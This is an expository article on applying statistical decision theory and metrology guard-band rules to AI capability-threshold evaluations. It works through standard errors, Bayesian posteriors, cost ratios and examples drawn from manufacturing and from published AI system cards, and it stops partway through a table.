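# Deciding near a capability threshold: expected loss, further testing and inconclusive verdicts

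## The decision an evaluator faces near a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at or above which its developer must apply stronger safeguards. These may include tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), filters on its answers, or limits on who may use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each adopted a safety framework with such thresholds, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Older safety-critical industries base their criteria on harm itself, measured as severity multiplied by likelihood. In frontier AI, the field developing the most capable models, the criteria are most often capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

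An evaluator tests which side of a threshold a model is on by running it on tasks and counting the successes. Because the number of runs is limited, the count can be too high or too low by chance, but somebody still has to act on it. This error hardly matters when the score is far from the threshold. If the threshold is a success rate of one half and the model succeeds at 3 tasks in 100, it is clearly below the threshold, and no statistical analysis is needed. The decision becomes difficult when the chance error is about as large as the distance between the score and the threshold. Statistical decision theory and metrology (the science of measurement) both have methods for choosing well in that situation, and most of them also apply to AI evaluations.

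### From words to a pass mark

Developers usually state their thresholds in words. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A model would meet another if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost. Neither threshold includes a test score, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed one, so a verdict can rest largely on judgement. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety document that accompanies a new model), Anthropic concluded in July 2026 that the model did not cross the threshold for automated AI research because it was not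 close to substituting for the company's researchers and engineers.

A test can inform such a verdict only after somebody has turned the threshold's wording into a set of tasks and a pass mark. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.5, and two of the results in the model's November 2025 system card were very close to the mark. On 45 hard software problems, the pass mark was a success rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials, and the model solved 21. On a suite of AI research tasks, a score under 0.6 would have ruled out the relevant threshold, and the model scored 0.604. The text of the card gives no margin of error for either number, so a reader cannot tell from it whether a second round of testing would have put both results on the same side of their marks as the first.

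### What 45 successes in 100 runs show

The later calculations use the following invented example. An evaluator sets the threshold T at a success rate of 0.50 on a set of tasks. If the model's rate is at or above T, it needs the full safeguards. She makes 100 independent runs, and the model succeeds in 45.

The evaluator cares about the model's true success rate, θ (theta), which is the share of runs the model would pass if she could test it without limit under the same conditions. She never observes θ and has only an estimate of it, the score of 0.45. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), a guide from the United Kingdom's accreditation service for testing laboratories, makes the same point about measured values in general. For language models, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed treating the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen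 population of questions. The score then estimates the average over that population, and a different draw would have produced a somewhat different score.

The standard error measures how much different. It is the standard deviation that the score would show if the evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times at the same size. For tasks that the model either passes or fails, with score s from n runs, the formula is

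standard error = √( s(1 − s) / n ).

In the example, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or about 0.050. The usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, runs from about 0.35 to 0.55, so the threshold is well inside it. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

The formula also needs the runs to be independent, and this condition fails more often than one might expect. Several questions about one text passage, or one question in ten languages, tend to succeed or fail together and so carry less information than their number suggests. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error about three times as large once he allowed for the grouping. An error of that size in the invented example would put the threshold only a third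 of a standard error away from the score. (The example avoids this by stipulating independence.)

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty in Claude Opus 4.5's software result. The score was 21 in 45, or 0.467, and the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.074, more than twice the 0.033 gap to the 0.50 mark. That formula overstates the error, because averaging ten trials per problem removes some of the noise. Miller works through a case where problem difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, and on that assumption ten trials reduce the standard error to about 0.047, which is still larger than the gap. If the 45 problems represent longer software tasks in general, the result was too close to the mark to show which side the model was on.

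### From a score to a probability

The evaluator's decision depends on the probability that θ is at or above T given the test result, which the standard error alone does not provide. Calculating this posterior probability requires a prior and a likelihood. The prior is a distribution that expresses how likely each value of θ seemed before the test. The likelihood is how probable the observed result would be under each value of θ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales the product so that the probabilities sum to one.

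Suppose the evaluator starts from a uniform prior, under which every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Before any run, the probability that θ is at least 0.50 is one half. After 45 successes and 55 failures, her posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters 46 and 56 (the successes plus one and the failures plus one), and the probability that θ is at least 0.50 falls to about 0.16. A normal approximation gives nearly the same answer, because the score is one standard error (0.05) below the threshold and about 16% of a normal distribution lies more than one standard deviation above its mean.

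So there is roughly a one-in-six chance that the model is at or above the threshold despite a score below it.

That figure depends on the prior as well as on the runs. If the model's predecessor had scored close to 0.50, the evaluator might have started with a probability of 0.80 that the new model was at or above the threshold, spread evenly over that range, with the other 0.20 spread evenly below. The same 45 successes would then lower the probability that the model is at or above the threshold to about 0.43. The uniform prior is a convenient starting point, but an evaluator who has results from earlier models in the same family has reason to replace it. The choice of prior matters less with many more runs, because the likelihood dominates, but with 100 runs and a result this close to the threshold, it can change the answer substantially.

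### Two ways to be right and two ways to be wrong

The evaluator can reach two basic verdicts. She can clear the model, which means treating it as below the threshold, or restrict it, which means treating it as at or above the threshold and applying the full safeguards. Either verdict can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

Metrologists face the same four outcomes when they use an imperfect measurement to decide whether a grocery scale or a sample of waste water meets a legal limit. Their international guide is JCGM 106, written by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology and reproduced by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It explains how to calculate the probability that an item meets its limit, and how to set the limit for measured values to balance the two possible errors.

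| Verdict | True success rate below T | True success rate at or above T |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Correct clearance (in metrology, valid acceptance) | **False clearance** (false acceptance) |
| Restrict | **False alarm** (false rejection) | Correct restriction (valid rejection) |

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are best avoided here, because metrology and AI evaluation use them in opposite senses. OIML lists "false positive" as another name for false acceptance, since the item passed when it should have failed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls deploying an unsafe model a false negative, since the test missed the danger. Anyone who takes a formula from one field and uses it in the other without noticing this difference will protect against the wrong error.

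The two errors also do different kinds of damage. A false clearance puts a model with a dangerous ability into use under safeguards meant for a weaker one. A false alarm makes the developer pay for protections the model did not need, and users wait longer or get less. In the invented example, a false clearance has a loss of 9 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. The unit is arbitrary because only the ratio will matter.

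Metrologists treat the limit as fixed, and the example treats T the same way, but real AI thresholds are less certain than this assumes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which tries to derive common thresholds for the whole industry, proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk but reports important quantitative uncertainties, and it finds even less data on biological risk. If T is set in the wrong place, measuring θ more carefully will not correct the error.

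### A model exactly at the threshold

The simplest way to reach a verdict is to ignore the uncertainty in the score, clearing the model if it scores below the threshold of 0.50 and restricting it otherwise. Metrologists call this simple acceptance. The rule behaves awkwardly near the threshold, as *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) showed for factories.

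Jiang and Yang studied an index of how reliably a manufacturing process stays within its specifications. A buyer may require the index to reach 1.33, and the supplier estimates it from perhaps 20 to 50 measurements. Jiang and Yang proved that if the true index equals the required value, the probability of approval tends to one half as the sample grows, and that no sample size removes this uncertainty. The mathematics is symmetrical, so the result also applies to AI models, which are cleared for a low value rather than a high one. It requires only that the estimate's errors approach a normal distribution as the sample grows, as they do for a success rate over independent runs.

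The chance that a score lands on the correct side of the threshold depends on the distance between the true value and the threshold, divided by the standard error. More runs shrink the standard error, so for any model off the threshold this ratio grows and the verdict becomes reliable. For a model exactly at the threshold, the distance is zero, so the ratio stays at zero however many runs are added, and the score keeps falling on either side about equally often.

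For a threshold of 0.50, the probability that the bare comparison clears a model works out as follows.

| True success rate | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.82 | more than 0.99 | more than 0.99 |
| 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The 0.46 is below one half because a tie at exactly 50 successes counts as reaching the threshold. A model with θ of exactly 0.50 needs the full safeguards, so every clearance in that row is a false clearance. The false clearance rate is nearly as high when θ is 0.51, at 38% with 100 runs.

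More testing narrows the region around the threshold where a model is easily misclassified. Jiang and Yang showed that the region's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of measurements. With 100 runs, any model within about 0.04 of the threshold has at least a one-in-five chance of being classified on the wrong side of it. With 10,000 runs, that distance falls to about 0.004, but a model within it still has at least a one-in-five chance of being misclassified.

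This result differs from UKAS's warning that under simple acceptance a measured value right at the limit carries a 50% risk of a false decision, although both involve one half. UKAS's figure is a probability about the true value, given the score. If the evaluator had seen 50 successes in 100, for example, her posterior probability under the uniform prior would have been one half. Jiang and Yang's result is about the score, given the true value. An evaluator can see from her results sheet whether the score is at the limit, but not whether θ is, since a model with θ at 0.50 may well score 0.45.

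Jiang and Yang resampled the measurements of 880 manufacturing dimensions, each measured 32 times, to see how often the approval would reverse. For the typical dimension it never did, but for about 8% of them it reversed in more than a fifth of the resamples. There is no reason to expect the same share among AI models, and a big jump between generations can take a model line from well below a threshold to well above it. But a line that improves in small steps has to pass through the unstable region near the threshold, and Claude Opus 4.5's scores of 21 in 45 and 0.604 look like those of a model in that region.

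The evaluator with 45 successes in 100 runs still has to decide what to do. If she only compares the score with the threshold, she will clear the model, which has a probability of about 0.84 of being correct. But wrongly clearing the model, which has a probability of about 0.16, would cause nine times the loss of wrongly restricting it. She could restrict the model on the present evidence, perhaps under a standing rule that a score must fall below the threshold by some margin (a guard band) before the model is cleared. She could also do more runs, which might move the probability away from 0.16 in either direction, or declare the result inconclusive and let that trigger a separate next step. Comparing the score with the threshold cannot help her choose among these options, because the comparison uses neither the 0.16 probability nor the losses of 9 and 1.

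## The expected-loss rule and the guard band it implies

The evaluator compares her two basic verdicts by multiplying the probability that each is wrong by the loss if it is. Clearing the model has an expected loss of 0.16 × 9 = 1.44, and restricting it has an expected loss of 0.84 × 1 = 0.84. So she should restrict the model, even though it is probably below the threshold.

The same comparison gives a general rule. Let p be the probability that θ is at or above T, given the test result. Let c₁ be the cost of a false clearance and c₂ the cost of a false alarm, each counted as the extra cost over the correct verdict. Then:

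expected loss of clearing = p × c₁

expected loss of restricting = (1 − p) × c₂

Clearing is at least as good as restricting when p × c₁ ≤ (1 − p) × c₂. Dividing both sides by c₂ leaves only the cost ratio, λ = c₁/c₂, so the condition becomes pλ ≤ 1 − p. Adding p to both sides gives p(1 + λ) ≤ 1, and therefore:

clear if p ≤ 1/(1 + λ).

The value 1/(1 + λ) is the break-even probability, at which the two verdicts have equal expected loss. In the example λ is 9, so the break-even probability is 0.10, and a probability of 0.16 is too high to clear the model.

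This is standard Bayesian decision theory. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, derived the same rule for approving manufacturing processes. It assumes that each error has a fixed cost, so a false clearance costs 9 whether θ is 0.51 or 0.90. (Losses that grow with the distance from the threshold need a different calculation.)

### From a probability to an acceptance limit

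The evaluator could calculate p after each test and compare it with 0.10. But a limit on the score itself is easier to publish before testing, and outsiders can check it without redoing the Bayesian calculation.

To find this limit, she can approximate her posterior for θ by a normal distribution centred on the score s, with the standard error (SE) as its standard deviation. The probability p is then the share of that distribution at or above T. It equals the break-even probability when the score is k standard errors below T, where k is the point on the standard normal distribution with a share λ/(1 + λ) below it and 1/(1 + λ) above it. The rule becomes:

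clear if s ≤ T − k × SE.

For λ = 9, k is 1.28, because 90% of a standard normal distribution is below 1.28. The guard band is 1.28 × 0.050 = 0.064, and the acceptance limit is 0.50 − 0.064 = 0.436. A score of 0.45 is below the threshold but above the acceptance limit, so the evaluator restricts the model. She could have cleared it only with 43 successes or fewer. The exact Beta posterior gives the same cut-off, since p is about 0.08 after 43 successes and about 0.12 after 44.

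| Cost ratio λ | Break-even probability | k | Acceptance limit, 100 runs | Acceptance limit, 400 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.458 | 0.479 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.436 | 0.468 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.418 | 0.459 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.384 | 0.442 |

Quadrupling the number of runs halves the guard band. If the evaluator had made 400 runs and the model had again scored 0.45, she would have cleared it at λ = 9.

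The limit is much less sensitive to the cost ratio. Raising λ from 9 to 99 multiplies the loss from a false clearance by eleven, but it less than doubles k and lowers the limit with 100 runs by only 0.052. So an evaluator who knows λ only roughly can still set a useful limit, and for most scores her verdict will not depend on the exact value.

### The cost ratio hidden in other rules

Jiang and Yang showed that several common approval rules have this form and differ only in k. A higher value of their index is better, so they add the guard band to the required value, whereas the AI evaluator subtracts it from the threshold. Comparing the bare score with the threshold corresponds to k = 0. Another common rule uses a one-sided 95% confidence bound, which corresponds to k = 1.645. In the AI setting, this rule clears a model only if the upper bound is below the threshold. In a loss-based rule,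 k comes from λ.

Because the form is the same, the calculation also works backwards, from any k to the cost ratio at which it would be the best choice. An evaluator who would rather not put a number on λ therefore still implies one by choosing a pass mark. The bare comparison implies a ratio of 1, which treats a false clearance as no worse than a false alarm. The 95% bound implies a ratio of 19. OIML's guide describes the default guard band in ISO 14253-1, an international standard for checking manufactured parts, as two standard uncertainties wide, which implies a ratio of about 43. (The standard uncertainty is metrology's counterpart of the standard error.) *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) likewise treats threshold and guard-band rules as implicit approximations to a rule that weighs costs.

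Claude Opus 4.5's software score was about 0.7 standard errors below the mark of 0.50, using the smaller of the two standard errors estimated earlier. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate was at or above 0.50 is then roughly 0.24. An evaluator who relied on this test alone should clear the model only if she thinks a false clearance is at most about three times as bad as a false alarm.

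The guard band can also be on the other side of the threshold. In OIML's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police want to be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. If their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of the reading, they should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. Under the expected-loss rule, this amounts to treating a wrongful ticket as 999 times as bad as a missed offence. A developer who restricts a model only after a test shows with 95% confidence that it is over the threshold makes the same kind of choice. In the running example, that developer would clear any model that scored below about 0.58, which is the best policy only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a false clearance.

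### What the guard band gains and what it costs

A guard band reduces false clearances and increases false alarms. For 100 runs, T = 0.50 and λ = 9, the effect depends on the model's true success rate as follows.

| True success rate | Probability of clearing, no guard band | Probability of clearing, with guard band | Expected loss, no guard band | Expected loss, with guard band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
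| 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 4.14 | 0.87 |
| 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 1.21 | 0.10 |

A model with θ of 0.45 does not need the full safeguards, but the evaluator restricts it 62% of the time with the guard band, compared with 18% without. In return, the guard band lowers the chance that she clears a model exactly at the threshold from 46% to about 10%. The 10% is close to the break-even probability because, as Jiang and Yang proved, the chance of approving a process exactly at the requirement tends to 1/(1 + λ) as the sample grows. The evaluator can therefore set this chance by choosing λ, whereas without the guard band it is fixed at about one half.

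Jiang and Yang tested their rule on simulated samples of 20 to 200 measurements from processes with true indices between 0.80 and 2.00. They applied each approval rule to the same samples, usually 10,000 samples per setting. As λ rose, false approvals fell and false rejections increased. Both changes were largest near the required value of 1.33, as in the table above.

Their headline figures are for samples of 32 and a process exactly at 1.33. At λ = 10, they report an average loss of 4.02 for the bare threshold and 0.55 for the cost-based rule, a reduction of 86%. At λ = 100 the reduction is 99%. These figures count every approval as an error and every rejection as correct, so a rule that never approved anything would have had zero loss. But by the paper's own definition, a process at exactly 1.33 meets the requirement, so the errors are the rejections. Counted that way, the average loss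 at λ = 10 would have been about 0.60 for the bare threshold and about 0.94 for the cost-based rule. The published accounting suits AI thresholds better, because a model exactly at T does need the safeguards. Even so, the figures describe a single point on the scale, the one most favourable to a strict rule.

When Jiang and Yang simulated data from a skewed (lognormal) distribution instead of a normal one, 99% of the samples passed the bare threshold. Under the cost-based rule, 94% still passed, or 91% when they estimated the failure probability by resampling the data. They scored nearly all of those approvals as errors. A guard band of k standard errors protects against the chance error that the standard error measures, but it does little when the estimate is systematically off.

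For their industrial case, Jiang and Yang used the 880 manufacturing dimensions from their work on unstable approvals. The bare threshold approved 396 of them. At λ = 10, the cost-based rule rejected 41 of those 396, and at λ = 50 it rejected 76. It never approved a dimension that the bare threshold had rejected. Nearly all the dimensions whose verdict changed were close to 1.33, so most dimensions got the same verdict under either rule.

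They also report that the cost-based rule lowered the estimated risk by 46% at λ = 10 for the dimensions with roughly normal data, and by 62% for the rest. These reductions are weaker evidence than they look, because Jiang and Yang scored both rules with the same estimated failure probabilities that the cost-based rule uses to decide. They used estimates because nobody knew which dimensions truly met the requirement. A rule that picks the action with the lower expected loss under those estimates cannot do worse when the same estimates provide the score. The case shows how many decisions change in a real factory, but not whether the changes were right.

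### What a prior does to the limit

The limit of 0.436 applies if the evaluator had no view about θ before the test. Suppose instead that results from earlier models give her a normal prior with mean 0.35 and standard deviation 0.10. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the score s, each weighted by one over its squared standard deviation. The weights are 1/0.10² = 100 for the prior and 1/0.05² = 400 for the test, so the posterior mean is 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × s. The posterior standard deviation is 1/√500, or about 0.045. The evaluator clears the model if the posterior mean is at least 1.28 posterior standard deviations below 0.50, which requires a score of about 0.466 or less. The prior has the same effect as 25 extra runs with a success rate of 0.35. After 45 successes, it lowers p from 0.16 to about 0.06, which reverses the verdict and clears the model.

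One objection is that a developer who wants a clearance can get a laxer limit without further testing by starting from a favourable prior. If the prior mean were 0.20, the limit would rise to 0.503, and the evaluator would clear a model that scored exactly at the threshold.

Metrologists have long used priors in this way. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) points out that the guide JCGM 106 is a Bayesian scheme that accounts for prior knowledge. In *Calculation of Measurement Uncertainty Using Prior Information* (1998), Phillips, Estler and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology worked out how much a factory could gain from using its past inspection records. In one example, where 95% of past parts had met the specification, using the records widened the range of acceptable readings by 7.8%. In another, with a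 less precise instrument and 99% of past parts within specification, it widened the range by 42%. With a false acceptance 15 times as costly as a false rejection, the cost of decision errors fell by 22% in the first example and 87% in the second. These savings assume that the prior matches the true distribution of parts.

In their second example, Phillips and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis, setting the standard deviations of the prior and of the measurement at half and at one and a half times their best values. The rule with the prior led to lower losses than the rule without it in every combination. An evaluator can test her own prior in the same way. If she keeps its standard deviation at 0.10, she can clear a model with 45 successes for any prior mean up to about 0.41. If she keeps the mean at 0.35 but doubles the standard deviation to 0.20, the highest score that clears the model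 falls to 0.443, and she has to restrict it. Her verdict therefore depends on how sure she was before the test, and she should report that along with the score.

She can also fix the prior before testing. According to OIML, laboratories typically apply a decision rule that they established and stated in advance. The prior can be part of that rule, which stops anyone from choosing it to fit the score but not from choosing an optimistic one beforehand. A variant from Phillips and colleagues limits the damage an optimistic prior can do, because the prior can shrink the guard band to zero but cannot move the acceptance limit past the specification.

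Before using historical data as a prior, Phillips and colleagues require a production process that is reasonably stable and free from drift, and they would investigate any measurement far from the historical average. These conditions are harder to meet in AI because developers build each model to be more capable than the last. A prior centred on the predecessor's score will therefore tend to be too favourable, and an evaluator who uses one should shift it upwards by the improvement she expects. If she cannot estimate that improvement, a wide prior is safer, and the limit will then be close to the original 0.436.

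### Guard bands from a fixed error rate

Many industries set the guard band by choosing an acceptable error rate and working out the limit that achieves it, without estimating costs. The two-uncertainty guard band of ISO 14253-1 is an example. OIML's guide explains that, if the errors are normally distributed, this band keeps the probability of accepting a bad part at or below 2.3% for any accepted reading.

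In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), Platte, Thomanek and their colleagues applied a similar idea to an AI system that uses the Earth's magnetic field to locate smartphones in underground mines. They trained each configuration many times and based the decision to roll out a system on the 5% quantile of the results, the level that only one training run in twenty falls below. One configuration decisively passed a test on its average, but its 5% quantile was less than a tenth of what guessing would achieve. The rule catches failures of this kind, but the 5% stays the same however much harm a wrong location would do to the user.

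OIML's most detailed example shows the possible drawback of fixing an error rate. A manufacturer makes ball bearings whose unwanted movement at right angles to the axis must be less than 2 µm. The average across all production is 1 µm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 µm, and about 4.2% of bearings exceed the limit. The test apparatus has a standard uncertainty of 0.25 µm. For economic reasons, the manufacturer wants at most 0.1% of all bearings to be defective and still pass inspection. The guide calculates the rates of accepting defective bearings and rejecting good ones for a range of guard bands, and finds that an acceptance limit of about 1.7 µm meets the target.

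At that limit, about 7.5% of all bearings made are good ones that fail inspection. One sentence in the guide describes this as a share of the bearings that fail, but the calculation gives a share of all bearings made. The manufacturer throws away about 75 good bearings for every defective one that passes. Whether this is sensible depends on what each error costs, which the 0.1% target does not take into account.

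It does, however, imply a cost ratio. On the guide's assumptions, a bearing measured at the acceptance limit has about a 3% chance of being defective. If that is the break-even probability, the manufacturer is treating accepting a defective bearing as roughly 30 times as costly as scrapping a good one. A laxer limit would save money if the true ratio were 5, and a stricter one would if it were 200.

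The 0.1% is also an average over everything the factory makes, including the many bearings nowhere near the limit, while the 3% applies to one bearing with a borderline reading. An AI evaluator usually has one model and one score, so the break-even probability of 0.10 in the running example should be compared with the 3%. A developer could truthfully report a very low average rate of false clearances across all its models and still have taken a large risk on the one model close to the threshold.

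### Guard bands from an economic analysis

OIML's guide leaves the choice between the two error rates to an economic analysis, which it does not carry out for the bearings. Phillips and Krystek (2014), in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, likewise treat evaluating the uncertainty as a technical activity and choosing a decision rule as a business decision that involves costs. Other metrologists have worked on how to choose the rule.

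Alistair Forbes treated conformity assessment as a Bayesian decision in 2006. For each possible measurement result, he chose the action with the lowest expected cost. The actions included accepting the item, rejecting it and measuring it again. Csaba Hegedűs of the University of Pannonia summarises this approach in a Hungarian-language paper, *A megfelelőség értékelésének átalakítása a bizonytalanságok és kockázatok figyelembevételével*. In *Optimised uncertainty and cost operating characteristics* (2010), Leslie Pendrill of Sweden's SP Technical Research Institute added the cost of testing to the cost of incorrect decisions and looked for the level of measurement effort that minimises the total.

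In *Risk-Based Consideration of Measurement Uncertainty in Decisions* (2014), Hegedűs kept the measurement fixed and searched for the guard band that gives the highest expected profit. He simulated a product whose true value averages 105 with a standard deviation of 4 and must be at least 100. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 2. The results below are for a false acceptance that costs 9 times as much as a false rejection.

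| Guard band | Width | Expected profit per item |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.47 |
| Industry standard (two standard deviations of the error) | 4 | 4.99 |
| Best for these costs | 1.62 | 6.34 |

The standard guard band is worse here than having none, because it rejects too many good items. At a cost ratio of 19 it is much better than none (4.91 against 2.52), but the best guard band achieves 5.69. The rule derived above, with the product's distribution as the prior, gives the same best width of 1.62. When the two errors cost the same, the best guard band in Hegedűs's table is −1.25, so the factory should accept some items that measure below 100. Because most of its products are good, an item that measures slightly under the limit is more likely to be a good one measured low than a bad one.

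The cost of each error should be measured against the correct decision in the same situation. In a real case from the same paper, a car-parts supplier moulds a fuel-pump housing and checks its diameter on small samples to decide whether the process needs correcting. Hegedűs values missing a needed correction at −19.31 and making it at −1.864, so the extra cost of missing it is 17.446. An unnecessary correction is valued at −1.492 and correctly leaving the process alone at 0.372, a difference of 1.864. The ratio of the two extra costs is about 9.4, which gives a break-even probability of 0.097. Dividing −19.31 by −1.492 instead would give a ratio of about 13 and a break-even probability of 0.072.

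Hegedűs criticises Forbes for leaving out the cost of correct decisions. The criticism also applies to AI thresholds, because a developer pays for safeguards whether or not the model needs them. The loss from a false clearance is therefore the harm it causes minus the cost of the safeguards the developer did not apply.

With the adjusted limits, the fuel-pump supplier saved about 37% of its control costs, or 0.86% of its total manufacturing cost. Hegedűs's Hungarian paper reports a larger gain for sensors in a car's stability-control system, where profit per item on one test rose by about 20%. Part of that gain may not come from balancing the two errors, because the new limits also corrected for the test equipment's known average error of −0.025 g (g being the acceleration of gravity), which was larger than its random error of 0.018 g. When he included the sensor's other 14 tests, the improvement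 shrank to between 1.5% and 3%.

Hegedűs also says that his method requires the user to describe both the measurement error and the measured property with probability distributions that fit well in the tails, where the errors occur. The number of outcomes must be finite, and each must have a finite monetary consequence. The fuel-pump supplier could base its figures on the cost of dismantling a housing and recovering the pump, but no AI developer has a comparable figure for the misuse of a model that it should have restricted.

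## What the errors cost and who sets the ratio

The running example uses a cost ratio of 9 without justification. To justify a ratio for a real model, an evaluator has to work out how much more each error would cost than the correct verdict.

### Harm on one side, delay on the other

After a false clearance, somebody may use the model for a cyberattack that better filters would have stopped, or the model may cause an accident while running with more access than it should have. If security is too weak, a thief can copy the weights and run the model without filters. Once the developer discovers the mistake, it can limit some of this harm by adding filters or withdrawing the model, but it cannot take back stolen or publicly released weights.

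A false alarm delays the release, so the developer loses revenue and users lose the work they would have done with the model. The filters added in response refuse some legitimate requests, for example from a virologist or a security engineer. Staff who build and run the unnecessary safeguards can't do other work, including work on models that need protection. Most of these losses stop when the developer finds the error and lifts the safeguards, though it does not get back the lost time.

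No AI developer appears to have published a monetary estimate of either error. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024, who generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking. In a public consultation that accompanied the survey, one response to the idea of risk-based thresholds was that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability." A developer should find the cost of a false alarm easier to estimate because it knows its own revenue and payroll, but it would still have to guess how much refusals cost its users.

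Metrologists often have to assume a ratio too. In *An Economic Model for the Value Attributable to High-Quality Calibrations*, King and Nayak (2023) modelled a firm that inspects its products and chooses its two error rates to minimise its own costs. In their example, passing a defective item costs twice as much as rejecting a good one, because the firm sends the customer a free replacement. That ratio leaves out anything the customer lost when the item failed. An AI developer that counted only its own costs would leave out larger losses to other people.

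### Losses that grow with the distance from the threshold

So far, the loss from each error has been fixed. Suppose instead that it grows in proportion to the distance between θ and T. King and Nayak describe a 2012 model by Usuda and Henson in which economic loss similarly depends on how far a product deviates from its target, even when the product is within its limits.

Let a be the slope of the loss from a false clearance and b the slope of the loss from a false alarm:

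loss from clearing = a × (θ − T) when θ is above T, and otherwise zero

loss from restricting = b × (T − θ) when θ is below T, and otherwise zero.

The evaluator uses the same normal approximation to her posterior as before. Let d be the number of standard errors by which the score is below the threshold, so d = (T − s)/SE. To find the expected loss of clearing, she needs the average amount by which a standard normal variable exceeds d, counting zero whenever it does not. This is the unit normal loss function:

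L(d) = φ(d) − d × (1 − Φ(d)),

where φ(d) is the height of the standard normal curve at d and Φ(d) is the share of the distribution below d. The two expected losses are then:

expected loss of clearing = a × SE × L(d)

expected loss of restricting = b × SE × (d + L(d)).

The additional d in the second line appears because a standard normal variable averages zero, so its average shortfall below d must be larger than its average excess above d by exactly d. The evaluator is indifferent when the two lines are equal. The standard error cancels, and with λ = a/b the condition becomes:

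(λ − 1) × L(d) = d.

For slopes of 9 to 1, this becomes 8 × L(d) = d. The solution is d = 0.86, since L(0.86) is about 0.108. The guard band therefore shrinks from 1.28 standard errors to 0.86, and with 100 runs the acceptance limit rises from 0.436 to 0.457.

| Cost ratio λ | Guard band in standard errors, fixed losses | Guard band in standard errors, growing losses | Acceptance limit with 100 runs, growing losses |
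|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.473 |
| 9 | 1.28 | 0.86 | 0.457 |
| 19 | 1.64 | 1.14 | 0.443 |
| 99 | 2.33 | 1.72 | 0.414 |

This change reverses the verdict in the running example. With 45 successes in 100 runs, clearing the model now has an expected loss of about 0.037 and restricting it about 0.054, so the evaluator clears it. The probability that the model is at or above the threshold is still 0.16. But if it is, θ is probably only slightly above 0.50, and because the loss grows with distance from the threshold, the loss from clearing it would be small.

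Fixed losses are the better model when crossing the threshold changes what people can do with the system. If an attack requires several steps, a model that can complete the last missing step may be far more dangerous than one that almost can. Fixed losses also suit a threshold that triggers the same legal penalty for any breach. Growing losses fit better when danger rises smoothly with ability and T is a convenient cutoff, as a success rate of 0.50 on a set of tasks usually is. Jiang and Yang's headline result, the 86% reduction in loss, is for a process exactly at its required value. Under growing losses, neither error would cause any loss at that point, so there would be no loss to reduce.

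Unnecessary safeguards cost a developer roughly the same whether θ is 0.49 or 0.20, but the harm from a false clearance may well grow as θ rises further above T. Suppose a false alarm always carries a loss of 1, and a false clearance carries a loss of 9 for every 0.10 by which θ exceeds T. With 100 runs, the best guard band is then about 0.62 standard errors, or 0.031. With 400 runs it falls to about 0.007, whereas under either simple model it only halves. The drop is larger here because a precise test makes it unlikely that a model cleared by mistake is far above the threshold.

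At a ratio of λ = 9, switching from fixed to growing losses moves the limit by 0.021, about as much as lowering λ from 9 to 4 with fixed losses, which moves it by 0.022. An evaluator should therefore choose the shape of the loss as carefully as the ratio.

### Ratios implied by familiar rules

Since nobody has good estimates, one option is to borrow a ratio from a field with more experience, but the ratio a rule implies depends heavily on the prior. If the prior is flat, any rule that allows an error probability of q at its limit implies a ratio of (1 − q)/q, which is 19 for the 95% rule. With the prior based on earlier models (mean 0.35, standard deviation 0.10), a pass mark set by the 95% rule implies a ratio of about 60.

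The ratio of 43 given earlier for ISO 14253-1 comes from an older edition. The current edition, ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), sets a default of 95% probability that the part meets its specification, which implies a ratio of 19. ISO also disregards any prior knowledge of the part, so the flat-prior calculation applies. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the international association of laboratory accreditation bodies, lists several other rules with their error probabilities.

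| Rule | Largest error probability at the limit | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 50% | 1 to 1 |
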